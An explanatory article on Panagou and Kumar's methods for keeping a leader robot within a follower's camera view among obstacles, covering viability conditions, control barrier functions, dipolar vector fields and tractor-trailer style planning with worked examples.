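# Dimitra Panagou and Vijay Kumar on keeping a leader robot in view among obstacles

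## The problem: following a robot that must stay in view

In a leader-follower formation, one robot, the leader, chooses the route, and each of the others positions itself relative to the robot ahead of it. Researchers have proposed such formations for exploration, surveillance, search and rescue, moving large objects, and automated highways where cars would follow one another closely. The leader needs a planned path, but a follower often needs only a camera pointed at the robot in front.

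Suppose one wheeled robot, the leader, is driving along a corridor and a second, the follower, is driving behind it. The follower uses a forward-facing camera to work out the leader's distance and its angle to the left or right of straight ahead, and sets its own speed and steering from those two measurements. The camera's field of view is a sector of the floor, limited in angle and range. If the leader leaves that sector, the follower loses the measurements it would need to turn back towards the leader. Visibility maintenance means keeping the leader inside the field of view at every moment.

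Dimitra Panagou and Vijay Kumar addressed this task for two robots in *Maintaining visibility for leader-follower formations in obstacle environments* (2012), presented at ICRA, a large annual robotics conference. Their longer journal version, *Cooperative Visibility Maintenance for Leader–Follower Formations in Obstacle Environments*, extended the method to larger groups and appeared in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in August 2014. By then Panagou was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Illinois. She had received her doctorate from Athens in 2012 and had spent two stays at the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Dimitra Panagou*. Kumar was a professor at Pennsylvania and a former director of that laboratory, and was on leave at the White House science office from 2012 to 2014, according to Penn Today's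 *Vijay Kumar Named Dean of Penn Engineering*.

### How the robots move

In the 2012 paper both robots follow the unicycle model, which describes a robot by its position (x, y) on the floor and its heading θ. The robot accepts two commands, a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the model is:

x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

θ′ = ω

The same speed v appears in the equations for x′ and y′, so the robot always travels along its heading and cannot slide sideways. Control engineers call such a robot nonholonomic, meaning that the directions in which it can move at any instant are restricted, even though the places it can eventually reach are not. A car, for example, cannot move sideways into a parking space but can get there by going back and forth. When the leader drifts towards the edge of the picture, the follower has to turn to bring it back to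 the middle, and turning also changes where the follower will drive next.

A follower steering by camera has no need of its own position on a map. What it needs is the leader's position relative to itself, which takes two variables: the distance ρ between the robots, and the bearing α, the angle between the follower's heading and the line of sight to the leader. Angles count as positive to the left. With subscripts L for the leader and F for the follower, the variables change as follows:

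ρ′ = −v_F cos α + v_L cos φ

α′ = −ω_F + (v_F/ρ) sin α + (v_L/ρ) sin φ

where φ = θ_L − θ_F − α

This notation comes from a later paper by Wang and colleagues (2019), *A Practical Leader–Follower Tracking Control Scheme*, which deals with robots among obstacles that are not mapped in advance. *Decentralized 2-D Control of Vehicular Platoons under Limited Visual Feedback*, by Verginis, Bechlioulis and colleagues, derives the same equations using different symbols. The angle φ is the leader's heading, measured from the line of sight. At φ = 0 the leader is driving straight away from the follower, and at φ = 90° it is crossing the follower's view from right to left.

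Each term has a plain meaning:

- −v_F cos α is the part of the follower's speed that closes the gap. With the leader dead ahead, all of the speed goes into closing it.
- v_L cos φ is the part of the leader's speed that opens the gap.
- −ω_F is the effect of the follower's own turning. When the follower turns left, the leader slides to the right in the picture at the same rate.
- (v_F/ρ) sin α is the effect of driving forward with the leader off-centre, which pushes it further off-centre, much as a road sign slides towards the edge of the windscreen while a car approaches it.
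- (v_L/ρ) sin φ is the effect of the leader's motion across the line of sight.

The last two terms have ρ in the denominator, so the leader's position in the image shifts faster when the robots are closer together. Following closely helps keep the leader within the camera's range, but it leaves the follower less time to react when the leader moves sideways. The leader's turning rate ω_L appears in neither equation, so spinning on the spot doesn't shift the leader in the image. The follower has to react only when the leader drives off in its new direction.

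The leader's speed v_L appears in both equations, but the follower does not control it. Without a radio link, the follower must either estimate that speed from its images or use a steering rule that works without it.

### The task

Panagou and Kumar set out the task in the abstract of the 2014 article. The obstacles are polygons, and their layout is available in advance. (Later researchers have criticised that last condition.) Each robot has a limited view, and the robots exchange no information, so that each one acts only on what is available to it locally. Within these conditions they divide the work:

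- The leader keeps both robots clear of the obstacles.
- The follower keeps the leader in view and avoids running into it.

In the 2012 abstract, Panagou and Kumar express the visibility requirement mathematically. The camera's limits define a visibility set K, and a pair of robots that starts in K must always remain in it. The follower should also settle into one of a set of desired positions relative to the leader and stay there, without leaving K on the way.

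In the 2014 abstract, the same pattern holds for more than two robots, with each follower responsible for keeping one target robot in view. Both papers test the controllers in simulation.

The follower has two commands, speed and turning rate, and must keep two quantities, distance and bearing, within limits. The limits leave it some slack, but not much for avoiding walls as well. The leader has no robot to keep in view, so it has most of the freedom to change how the pair rounds a corner. Panagou and Kumar therefore have the leader plan for both robots, as though it were a tractor pulling a trailer. Each robot still depends on the other. If the follower strays from its place, the leader's plan relies on the wrong position for it, and if the leader turns too sharply, the follower may have no command that keeps the leader in view.

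### Why a corner is hard

The two duties can conflict at a corner. Verginis and colleagues simulated a camera with a range of 2 metres and a 90-degree angle of view, so the follower loses sight of the leader at a bearing of 45 degrees to either side. Suppose a follower with this camera is in a corridor 80 centimetres wide that bends left at a right angle. Both robots travel along the middle of the corridor at half a metre per second, one metre apart. When the leader reaches the middle of the bend, it turns left on the spot and drives on. The follower has three obvious responses.

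The follower could drive straight on towards the bend along the leader's track, which is clear of the walls. But the leader starts to move left in the camera image at half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second, and this rate doubles within a second because the gap is shrinking and the leader is by then well off-centre. After one second, the bearing reaches 45 degrees and the leader goes out of view.

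If the follower stops to wait, the inner corner of the wall comes between the two robots after about 1.3 seconds. The leader is still within the camera's range and, at a bearing of only 34 degrees, within its angle of view, but the wall hides it. An obstacle can block the view even when neither robot is near it.

The remaining choice is to keep driving while turning to hold the leader in the centre of the picture. The follower then never loses sight of the leader, but it cuts the corner. The leader's path stayed 40 centimetres from the inner corner of the wall, while the follower's centre passes about 10 centimetres from it, so any round robot more than 20 centimetres across hits the wall.

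The follower therefore needs a path between the one safest from the walls, where it loses sight of the leader, and the one that keeps the leader centred, where it hits the wall. On such a path the leader is off-centre but still in view. How much room the follower has depends largely on how the leader drives. The leader can leave more room by slowing down, which shrinks the term (v_L/ρ) sin φ, or by swinging wide where the corridor allows. If it chooses its turn only to get itself round the corner, it doesn't account for the room the follower needs.

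### What earlier work had left out

Kumar had worked on camera-based formations more than ten years earlier. In *A Vision-Based Formation Control Framework* (2002), Das, Fierro, Kumar and colleagues built three robots, each on the chassis of a radio-controlled toy truck. Each robot's only sensor was an omnidirectional camera, which combines a lens with a curved mirror to see all the way round. A follower with such a camera doesn't have to keep its leader within a narrow field of view, and the design uses this in two places.

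The basic following rule controls the follower's separation from the leader and its bearing, which here means its position around the leader (180 degrees is directly behind), not the angle at which its camera would see the leader. This uses both of the follower's commands, so nothing directly controls its heading relative to the leader's. Das and colleagues proved that separation and bearing converge exponentially to the desired values and that the heading error stays bounded, provided that the leader keeps moving forward, its turning rate is limited, and the robots do not start out facing opposite ways. That is good enough with an all-round camera, but the bound might be too loose for a 90-degree camera, because a follower can be in exactly the right place and still be pointing the wrong way to see the leader.

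The other is the treatment of obstacles, which the 2002 design leaves to the follower. When an obstacle comes within a set distance, the follower switches to a rule that controls its distances from the leader and the obstacle. Because it has only two commands, it can control only these two quantities and must stop controlling the bearing. The follower may therefore swing round to any side of the leader that the obstacle requires. A robot with a forward-facing camera would be likely to lose sight of the leader this way, just when it is also avoiding an obstacle. Das and colleagues acknowledged a different weakness, that the scheme has obvious limitations in maze-like surroundings.

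The 2002 paper by Das and colleagues took some account of sensor limits, although Verginis and colleagues later wrote that work with omnidirectional cameras had ignored them. Das and colleagues included a maximum range at which one robot can detect another, and based their switching rules largely on it. A robot that could detect two possible leaders followed both, a robot that could detect one followed that one, and a robot that could detect none navigated by itself until it found one. They also expected obstacles to block the line of sight between robots. When that happened, the team switched to a less accurate way of working out positions (typical range errors rose from 3–5% to 10%). Das and colleagues therefore planned for a robot to lose its leader and recover, whereas Panagou and Kumar set out to ensure that the loss never happened.

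The two designs are more alike in how they handle communication. Das and colleagues had one version in which the robots shared measurements and another in which they did not. In the second, the follower estimated the leader's speed and turning rate from the observed range and bearing with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It worked on real hardware. In one trial the leader drove in a circle at 0.4 metres per second with a follower 0.6 metres behind, and when the experimenters held the follower back by hand for five seconds, it recovered its position within a few seconds of release. The 2012 and 2014 papers add a harder requirement on the camera, but the evidence that the controllers meet it comes from mathematics and simulation, with no such physical test.

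Morbidi, Bullo and Prattichizzo had studied robots with a limited field of view before Panagou and Kumar did. Their 2008 paper, *On visibility maintenance via controlled invariance for leader-follower Dubins-like vehicles*, posed visibility maintenance for a leader and a follower as a problem in its own right. Their 2010 paper, *Visibility maintenance via controlled invariance for leader-follower Dubins-like vehicles*, gave a fuller treatment with limits on the vehicles' speeds and turning rates. They treated the leader as an outside disturbance that can move in any way within its limits, and the follower has to compensate. This approach is sensible on an open floor, where nothing in particular steers the leader one way or another.

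Among walls, the leader has reasons to manoeuvre, and no follower could match some of its manoeuvres without hitting something. Panagou and Kumar added obstacles to the problem and gave the leader a share of the work, which is what "cooperative" means in the title of their 2014 article. The combination was not easy to take on. Verginis and colleagues, who cite the article for its handling of camera limits, solved their own version of the problem for a line of eight vehicles on an open plane and left obstacle avoidance for future work.

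## How a camera's limits become a safety constraint

A few inequalities are enough to describe what a camera can see. For two unicycle robots on a flat floor, Suganda, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Perception Aware Safe Leader Follower System via Control Barrier Methods*, use four, two for distance and two for angle. With ρ for the distance to the leader and α for its bearing, as before, they are:

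ρ_min ≤ ρ ≤ ρ_max

−α_max ≤ α ≤ α_max

The visibility set K contains every combination of relative position and heading that satisfies all four inequalities. Panagou and Kumar also build K from inequality constraints in their 2012 abstract, but they do not list them there. The distance has a lower limit, ρ_min, because a depth camera cannot measure very close objects. This limit also prevents collisions between the two robots if ρ_min is larger than the sum of their radii. The inequalities do not restrict the leader's heading, so the leader may face any direction as long as it stays in the sector.

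Maintaining visibility means keeping K forward invariant, so that a system that starts inside K stays inside it for all later time. This differs from converging to a goal, because a follower could lose the leader for two seconds, find it again and still finish in the right place without K being forward invariant.

Panagou and Kyriakopoulos, in *Control of underactuated systems with viability constraints* (2011), count limited sensing among the sources of hard state constraints, which a system must never violate. Many controllers instead add up penalties for things such as being out of place or using too much power, then choose the command with the lowest total. If visibility were one of those penalties, the controller could let the leader slip five degrees out of view whenever that reduced the other penalties enough. The follower would then lose the measurements it needs to recover, which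 is a good reason to treat the edge of the view as a hard limit.

### The condition at the edge

Panagou and Kyriakopoulos write each constraint as a function c_j of the state q, the list of positions and angles that describes the system. For the left edge of the view, for example, c = α − α_max. K is the set of states at which every c_j is zero or negative.

If every c_j is negative, the system is in the interior of K, and any motion the robot can make is allowed for the moment. If some c_j equals zero, the system is on the edge, and its velocity q′ has to satisfy

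∇c_j · q′ ≤ 0

The gradient ∇c_j points in the direction of c_j's fastest increase, which is straight out of K. The product is the rate at which c_j changes, and under the condition it must not be positive. At the left edge of the view, the condition is α′ ≤ 0, so the leader may move along the edge or back towards the centre, but no further left. If two constraints reach their limits together, the velocity has to satisfy both conditions. A viable control is a command that produces a velocity satisfying every condition that applies.

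The velocities that pass the test at a given state form a set called the contingent cone. For a person in a room, the cone would contain every direction when they stand in the middle, half of the directions when their back is to a wall, and a quarter when they are in a corner.

A nonholonomic robot can move in fewer directions because it cannot slide sideways. It has a viable control only if it can produce a velocity that lies in the contingent cone. A unicycle robot can always meet this condition by stopping if its target is stationary, but it may not be able to if it is following a moving leader, because the leader can drive out of view while the follower stands still. A robot able to move in any direction could copy the leader's velocity and keep the leader in the same place in the image. A unicycle robot with its leader 30 degrees off-centre can use only 87% of its speed to close the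 gap.

Panagou and Kyriakopoulos tested the condition on a simulated marine vehicle with two rear thrusters and no side thruster. Its camera had to keep a fixed target on a vertical surface in view while the vehicle moved to a position straight in front of the target. They began with a controller that reliably reached the goal but did not account for K. The target was in view at the start and would have been in view at the goal, but on the way it passed out of the left side of the picture. At the edge, the forward motion and the turn were both increasing c, and the vehicle's sideways drift, which it can't command directly, was too weak to cancel them. They fixed this by switching gradually between two controllers to turn the vehicle towards the target whenever it neared the edge.

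The target in that test never moved. In *Cooperative formation control of underactuated marine vehicles for target surveillance* (2013), Panagou and Kyriakopoulos applied the same formulation to a leader-follower formation of marine vehicles, again without communication but this time with persistent environmental disturbances.

### How much the leader's motion matters

In an invented example, the follower's camera has a range of 2 metres and a view of 30 degrees to either side, and the leader's speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second. The leader is in the far left corner of the view, so its distance (ρ = 2 m) and bearing (α = 30°) are both at their limits. The follower has to choose a speed v_F and a turning rate ω_F that keep both from increasing, but it has no information about which way the leader will move next.

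The distance grows fastest if the leader drives straight away from the follower. To hold it, the follower needs

v_F cos 30° ≥ 0.5, so v_F ≥ 0.577 m/s

The bearing grows fastest if the leader drives to the left across the line of sight. At a speed of 0.577 m/s, the follower needs

ω_F ≥ (0.577/2) sin 30° + 0.5/2 = 0.144 + 0.25 = 0.394 rad/s

or about 23 degrees per second. With these two commands the pair stays in K for the moment, whatever the leader's heading. If the follower's top speed were 0.55 m/s, it would have no viable control against a leader driving straight away, even though it is the faster robot. A robot that could slide sideways would need only 0.5 m/s.

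The follower needs part of this effort only because it lacks information about the leader's motion. The leader can't drive directly away from the follower and directly across its view at the same time, so the two worst cases never coincide. A follower given the leader's speed and heading could adjust its own speed accordingly, and would never need to turn faster than 0.289 rad/s to hold this position.

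The calculation works only because the leader's speed has a limit. If the limit were 1 m/s, both of the follower's commands would have to double, and with no limit, no follower could be fast enough. The near edge of K can be harder still. If the leader is straight ahead of the follower at the minimum distance and drives toward it at 0.5 m/s, the follower has to reverse at least as fast. A follower that cannot reverse has no viable control. A cooperating leader, as in Panagou and Kumar's scheme, can avoid driving toward its follower.

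Morbidi and colleagues worked out general requirements for a leader that offers no such help. Their vehicles cannot stop or reverse. Each travels at a speed of 1 (in whatever units), which it can raise or lower by at most V, and turns at a rate of at most Ω. Their visibility set is a box centred on a point at distance d ahead of the follower. The leader may be up to a in front of or behind that point and up to a to either side of it, and its heading may differ from the follower's by at most b. If d is greater than a and b is no more than a right angle, the follower can keep the leader in the box when three conditions hold:

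V_F ≥ V_L (1 + a sin b / (d − a)) + 1 − cos b + ab / (d − a)

Ω_F ≥ (V_L sin b + b) / (d − a)

Ω_L ≤ (1 − V_L) sin b / (d + a)

Suppose d is 2 metres, a is half a metre, b is 30 degrees, and the leader's speed stays within 10% of 1 metre per second. The follower must then be able to vary its speed by about 43% either way, from 0.57 to 1.43 metres per second, and to turn at 0.38 radians per second. The leader may turn at no more than 0.18 radians per second, because the box, unlike a camera sector, restricts the difference in heading.

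These conditions are sufficient but probably stricter than necessary. Morbidi and colleagues replaced the true equations of motion with linear ones whose coefficients are uncertain. The linear equations cover every motion the robots can make, along with some they can't, and the follower has to be able to handle all of them. This simplifies the test, because for a box the edge condition only needs to be checked at the corners. A box suits a sensor with an all-round view better than it suits a forward-facing camera, whose view narrows to a point at the lens.

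Panagou and Kumar's follower robot doesn't need messages from the leader. It measures the leader's relative position and heading, multiplies them by fixed numbers to get its commands, and depends on the leader staying within its limits.

### Acting before the edge

The viability condition constrains a robot only once it reaches the edge of K, and a robot that arrives there at full speed may be unable to change its velocity in time. Designers therefore want a rule that takes effect earlier.

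*Multi-objective control for multi-agent systems using Lyapunov-like barrier functions* (Panagou, Stipanovic and Voulgaris, 2013), which came soon after Panagou's work with Kumar, combined a robot's constraints and its destination in a single function. Researchers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles at a goal. Its value falls as the system moves and is lowest at the goal, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A Lyapunov-like barrier function adds walls to the bowl that rise without limit at the edge of the allowed set. If the robot always moves so that the value falls, it can't reach the edge, where the value is infinite.

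The construction appears in lecture slides by Panagou (2019), *Multi-Agent Control for Safety-Critical Systems*. It starts from −ln c, where c is now positive inside the set and zero at the edge, and then adjusts this function so that both its value and its slope are zero at the goal. For the left edge of the 30-degree view, with the goal of having the leader straight ahead, the result is

r(α) = −ln((30 − α)/30) − α/30

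with α in degrees. The value of r is 0.07 at a bearing of 10 degrees, 0.43 at 20 degrees and 2.4 at 29 degrees, and goes to infinity at 30. Panagou compares these functions to the penalties used in optimisation. Unlike an ordinary penalty, though, this one becomes infinite at the edge, so no finite gain elsewhere could justify crossing it.

When a single function combines several constraints with a goal, their slopes can cancel out away from the goal, and a robot that simply follows the combined slope can get stuck there. Panagou acknowledges such points in the slides, where the theorem guarantees convergence "almost surely". The robots also had more information than those in the 2014 article. In *Distributed Control of Robot Swarms* (2016), a book chapter on the same method, Panagou and colleagues have the leader send each follower its destination, and nearby followers exchange their positions,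 headings and velocities.

A control barrier function separates safety from the goal. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller has to satisfy

h′ + κh ≥ 0

everywhere in the set, where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, h may decrease, but no faster than κ times its current value. For the left edge of the view, take h = 30° − α and κ = 1 per second. At a bearing of 20 degrees, h is 10 degrees, so the bearing may grow by at most 10 degrees per second. At 25 degrees the limit is 5 degrees per second, and at 30 degrees it is zero. Even if the bearing always grows as fast as the rule permits, the remaining margin shrinks from 10 degrees to 3.7 after one second and to half a degree after three, but never reaches zero.

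At the edge, h is zero, so the condition becomes h′ ≥ 0, which is the viability condition with the sign reversed. A larger κ lets the robot approach the edge faster and leaves it less time to slow down. Panagou returned to the connection in *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020), written with Usevitch and Garg. They used tangent cones, which are closely related to the contingent cone, to show how a robot with limited inputs can stay inside several sets at once, even if its commands change abruptly. Their proof requires that, at the edge of each set, some available command moves the system strictly inward, whereas the older condition also allows motion along the edge.

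The barrier condition usually serves as a filter that replaces each command proposed by another controller with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. Because the condition is linear in the follower's speed and turning rate, finding that command is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

For example, suppose the leader is one metre away at a bearing of 20 degrees and is crossing to the left at 0.5 m/s. The formation controller proposes a speed of 0.5 m/s and a turning rate of 0.3 rad/s. With κ = 1 per second, the bearing would then grow by about 21 degrees per second, more than twice the limit of 10. If a change of 0.1 m/s counts the same as a change of 0.1 rad/s, the nearest acceptable command is 0.44 m/s and 0.476 rad/s, so the follower slows down a little and turns much harder.

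### A recent test with flying robots

Santjoko, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed 3D Leader–Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety*, applied this method to quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. In three dimensions the camera's view is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. If x is the leader's distance along the camera's axis, y its sideways offset and z its vertical offset, and if the camera's full angles of view are Φ horizontally and Θ vertically, the frustum has six barrier functions, one for each face:

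- x − x_near and x_far − x, for the near and far faces
- x tan(Φ/2) + y and x tan(Φ/2) − y, for the two sides
- x tan(Θ/2) + z and x tan(Θ/2) − z, for the bottom and top

All six must stay at or above zero. The filter changes the formation controller's command as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for each face.

Santjoko and colleagues compared a follower that had the filter with an otherwise identical one that didn't. In a simulated cave, the formation widened on reaching an open chamber, and the desired positions came into conflict with the camera's view. The filter intervened from about 9 to 18 seconds into the run and kept the leader in the frustum, while the unfiltered follower lost it. In another run, the leader braked suddenly at a dead end, and only the unfiltered follower overshot and lost the leader to one side.

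They then flew Crazyflie quadrotors, a small research model, behind a leader tracing a figure of eight. While the desired formation kept the leader in the camera's view, the average errors were about 4 centimetres in distance, 0.020 radians in elevation and 0.058 radians in relative heading. When the desired elevation moved towards the unsafe region, the filter was active for about 24 seconds and the leader stayed in the frustum, whereas it left the frustum without the filter.

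Panagou and Kumar had no physical evidence of this kind, but the problem here is easier than theirs in several ways. A quadrotor can slide sideways, so its four commands (three directions of travel and a turning rate) are enough to produce any relative motion, as long as its speed has no limit. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the positions because the aircraft were too small to carry the sensors, so a follower that lost sight of its leader lost no information. The simulated flight took place in a cave, but all six constraints concern the view rather than the walls.

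The proof also assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable command and that the aircraft carries it out exactly. When the speed limits rule out every acceptable command, Santjoko and colleagues let the filter break a constraint with a very large penalty in the optimisation, so visibility is no longer a hard constraint in those cases.

The largest difference from Panagou and Kumar's setting is that the leader in this system transmits its velocity, which appears in the barrier condition, to the follower. Suganda and colleagues likewise assume that the leader sends its speed, turning rate and heading over a wireless link. In the example of the crossing leader, the filter could not have calculated its correction without the leader's speed and direction. A follower without a radio could assume the worst case and use the leader's top speed, but it would then usually turn harder than it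 needs to.

Barrier functions can also work without a radio link, however. Won and Ahn, in *Vision-based Formation Control with Control Barrier Function*, defined theirs on the leader's pixel coordinates in the camera image, for nonholonomic robots that do not communicate. *Connectivity Preserving Decentralized UAV Swarm Navigation in Obstacle-laden Environments without Explicit Communication* (2024) also avoids data transmission, and adds barrier constraints to keep the line of sight unobstructed and the distance between neighbours within upper and lower limits. According to the paper, there may be no command that satisfies all of these constraints at once.

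## How the follower and the leader are steered

The follower has to keep the leader in view, reach its place in the formation, and face the correct direction when it arrives. Reaching that place facing the correct direction is hard for a robot that cannot slide sideways. If it drives straight to a place ahead and to its right, it arrives pointing to the right. According to the 2014 abstract, Panagou and Kumar maintain the formation's shape with dipolar vector fields. A vector field assigns a direction to every point on the floor, and a robot follows the field by turning to the direction at its current position and driving on.

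### A field that sets the final heading

An electric dipole is a pair of opposite charges very close together, and its field lines leave on one side and loop back on the other. In 2011 Panagou, Tanner and Kyriakopoulos, in *Control of nonholonomic systems using reference vector fields*, turned this pattern into a formula for steering:

F(x) = λ(p·x)x − p(x·x)

Here x is the robot's position measured from the goal, p is a vector pointing in the desired final heading, and λ is a number that controls the shape of the curves. The dots stand for scalar products. If the robot should finish facing along the x axis, then p = (1, 0), and with λ = 3 the components are:

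F_x = 2x² − y²

F_y = 3xy

Only the direction of F matters for the heading. With distances in metres and y counted to the left, three points show the pattern:

- At (−2, 0), directly behind the goal, F = (8, 0). The field points straight at the goal, and the robot arrives with the right heading.
- At (−1, 1), F = (1, −3), which is 72 degrees to the right of the final heading. The goal itself is only 45 degrees to the right, so the robot heads for the axis more steeply than a direct route would take it.
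- At (1, 0), directly in front of the goal, F = (2, 0), which points away from the goal.

A robot that starts at (−1, 1) gradually straightens out as it follows the curve. Half a metre from the goal its heading is 38 degrees to the right, at ten centimetres it is 16 degrees, and at the goal it is zero.

The point in front of the goal is less of a problem than it looks, because the robot may reverse. If β is the field's direction at the robot's position, the turning rate is

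ω = −k(θ − β) + β′

The term β′ matches the change in the field's direction as the robot moves, and the other term removes the remaining heading error. With k = 1 per second, the error shrinks by 63% every second. The robot's speed is proportional to its distance from the goal, and it drives forwards if the goal is ahead and backwards if the goal is behind. A robot at (1, 0) that faces along the field therefore reverses to the goal.

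The controller switches suddenly between forward and reverse, and some jump of this kind is hard to avoid. Panagou and colleagues point out that no controller can stabilise a nonholonomic robot at a single position and heading if it varies continuously with the robot's state and does not vary with time. The field's direction is also undefined at the goal, so a robot that starts there with the wrong heading needs a separate rule to turn it on the spot.

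Panagou, Tanner and Kyriakopoulos use λ = 2 for the unicycle in a longer 2015 paper, *Control Design for a Class of Nonholonomic Systems Via Reference Vector Fields*. The curves are then circles tangent to the axis at the goal, while λ = 3 gives the field lines of a real dipole. For any λ above 1, every curve off the axis begins and ends at the goal. Rotating p rotates the whole pattern, so a designer can choose any final heading.

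### Where the field breaks visibility

The formula for F contains nothing about the camera. In the failed marine-vehicle run described in the previous section, Panagou and Kyriakopoulos had the vehicle follow the λ = 3 field to a goal half a metre in front of the target.

A vehicle that follows the field can lose sight of the target. In an invented example, the vehicle is at (−1, 1) relative to that goal, 1.5 metres from the target's wall and one metre to the left of the target's centre line. The field points 72 degrees to the right, but the target is only 34 degrees to the right. Once the vehicle has lined up with the field, the target is 38 degrees left of straight ahead, outside the view of a camera that sees 30 degrees to either side. Tuning the controller to follow the field more accurately would not help, because the wide swing gives the vehicle its final heading.

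Panagou and Kyriakopoulos keep the field but reduce its influence near the edge of the view. They compute two commands, a convergent one that follows the field to the goal and a viable one that keeps the target in view, and mix them:

u = σ u_conv + (1 − σ) u_viab

The same formula applies to the turning rate. The weight σ depends on the constraint function c, which is negative inside K and zero at its edge. In the marine example, −c is the width of wall still visible between the target and the edge of the picture. The designer picks a value c* at which blending starts. The weight is σ = 1 while c is below c*, and σ = c/c* when c is between c* and zero.

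Suppose c* = −0.2, so blending starts when 20 centimetres of wall remain visible beyond the target. If the margin shrinks to 5 centimetres, then c = −0.05 and σ = 0.25, so a quarter of the command comes from the field and three quarters from the viable controller. At the edge, σ is zero and the viable controller acts alone. Its command must satisfy the viability condition there, so the designer chooses gains that ensure it does.

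For the viable turn, Panagou and Kyriakopoulos steer the vehicle towards the target, which brings the target back to the middle of the picture. If both controllers use the same gain and the field's direction changes slowly, the mixture amounts to steering towards a weighted average of the field's direction and the target's. In the invented position above, with σ = 0.25, that average is 43 degrees to the right, and the target would be about 10 degrees off-centre instead of 38. As the margin recovers, σ rises and the vehicle turns back towards the field's direction.

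Each of the two side edges of the camera's view has its own weight. Panagou and Kyriakopoulos use either the smaller weight or the product of the two, so that the viable controller takes over completely at either edge. Their simulation of the corrected scheme used the smaller weight. The vehicle started with the target near the left edge, and the blending kept the target in view. When the target later moved closer to the right edge, the weight for that side took effect.

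### A set of goals instead of one

The proof that the vehicle reaches its goal assumes that it follows the field, which it stops doing when the commands are blended (σ below 1). The viable command only points the vehicle at the target and does not bring it round to the position straight in front. Convergence to that position is therefore guaranteed only if blending never starts.

Panagou and Kyriakopoulos therefore relax the goal. They accept any position (x_d, y_d) at the desired distance d from the target, provided that the vehicle faces the target and stays in K:

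x_d² + y_d² = d²

The simulated vehicle settled at one of these positions. In an inspection task, the camera may therefore end up viewing the target at a slant. A follower robot under the same rule could end up behind its leader and to one side. At a distance of one metre and an angle of 20 degrees, it would be 34 centimetres out of line, which could be a serious problem in a narrow corridor, though it matters little on an open floor.

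### How much the wheeled robots share

The blending formula was used for the 2011 marine vehicle, and the published descriptions of the wheeled robots support only part of the comparison between the two systems. Both have a goal set, but in their 2012 abstract Panagou and Kumar do not define the wheeled follower's set as an arc of fixed radius. In the 2014 abstract they add the dipolar fields and attribute the visibility guarantee to "set-theoretic methods". Neither abstract mentions switching between convergent and viable commands.

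The closest link is the 2013 work on marine formations, in which Panagou and Kyriakopoulos combined dipolar fields with viability-based switching for vehicles that follow a leader. The 2014 design probably uses a similar switch, since the marine work falls between the two papers on wheeled robots, but this is an inference. The exact field is also uncertain. In *Motion Planning and Collision Avoidance using Non-Gradient Vector Fields* (2014), Panagou uses the λ formula and notes that this construction differs from the one in the article with Kumar.

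The 2011 steering law for the unicycle assumes that the goal stands still, but a follower's place in the formation moves with its leader. Suppose the leader drives straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second and the follower's speed is its distance from its place multiplied by 1 per second. The follower then trails half a metre behind its place, where its speed matches the leader's. A follower that measured the leader's speed could add it to its own command and close the gap. According to *Coordination of Multiple Robotic Vehicles in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* (2021), a later study of the same task, Panagou and Kumar's scheme needs no velocity measurements.

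### The leader as a tractor

The follower's rules so far do not account for the walls. Panagou and Kumar leave that task to the leader by treating the formation as a tractor-trailer system.

The equations of motion from the first section show why the comparison fits. Suppose that the follower keeps the leader dead ahead at a constant distance. Setting α, α′ and ρ′ to zero gives:

v_F = v_L cos φ

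ω_F = (v_L/ρ) sin φ

These equations also describe a trailer hitched to the centre of a tractor by a rigid bar of length ρ. The camera and the follower's controller take the place of the bar. If φ exceeds 90 degrees, v_F becomes negative and the follower has to reverse, so the leader must not double back too sharply if the follower is to keep moving forward.

Like a trailer, the follower cuts corners. In a steady turn, the leader drives round a circle of radius R and the follower drives round a smaller one. The line of sight between them is tangent to the follower's circle, so by Pythagoras that circle has radius √(R² − ρ²), where ρ is the distance between the robots. With the robots one metre apart and R = 1.25 metres, the follower's circle has a radius of 0.75 metres, half a metre less than the leader's. At R = 3 metres, the difference is only 17 centimetres.

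To plan for both robots, the leader has to keep the whole strip between their two tracks clear of obstacles, with room for the robots' bodies on either side. A wider turn makes the strip narrower but takes more floor space. The leader can predict the follower's track from its own route, without receiving messages, as long as the follower behaves like the trailer in the plan. A real follower sometimes lets its leader drift off-centre, so the plan needs extra margin.

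### Dividing the floor into cells

The leader chooses its route through the map with what *Coordination of Multiple Robotic Vehicles in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* describes as a hybrid feedback motion planner, based on a cell decomposition of the free space. The decomposition divides the floor between the obstacles into simple pieces, called cells. The planner is hybrid because it combines a discrete choice, the order in which to visit the cells, with continuous steering inside each one.

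*Smoothly Blending Vector Fields for Global Robot Navigation*, a 2005 paper by Lindemann and LaValle, illustrates the general method with an earlier planner. The planner defines one vector field for each convex cell and another for each face between neighbouring cells, then blends them into a single smooth field whose curves lead to the neighbourhood of the goal. The time to prepare the fields grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

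The corridor from the first section, with its right-angle bend, can be split into three rectangles, one for each arm and a square for the bend. The discrete plan goes from the first arm to the square and then to the second arm. Within each rectangle, the field has to point towards the next one and never out through a wall.

Convex cells also help the follower keep the leader in view. A straight line between any two points in a convex cell stays inside it, so no wall can come between two robots in the same cell, although the camera's limits on angle and range still apply. Walls can block the view again once the leader crosses into another cell. When the robots are in different arms of the corridor, the line between them can pass through the inner corner, which is how the waiting follower in the first section lost its leader.

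This kind of method needs a decomposition and a separate plan that fixes the order of the cells, which Panagou considered drawbacks. Panagou's alternative, for a single robot among circular obstacles, needs neither. Far from any obstacle, the robot follows a dipolar field with λ = 2 to its goal. Close to an obstacle, on the side away from the goal, the robot follows a field with λ = 1, whose circular curves take it around the obstacle. On the side nearer the goal, the field has λ = 0, and its straight lines lead towards the goal. A weight that changes smoothly with distance from the obstacle blends these two fields with the λ = 2 field, much as σ does near the edge of the camera's view.

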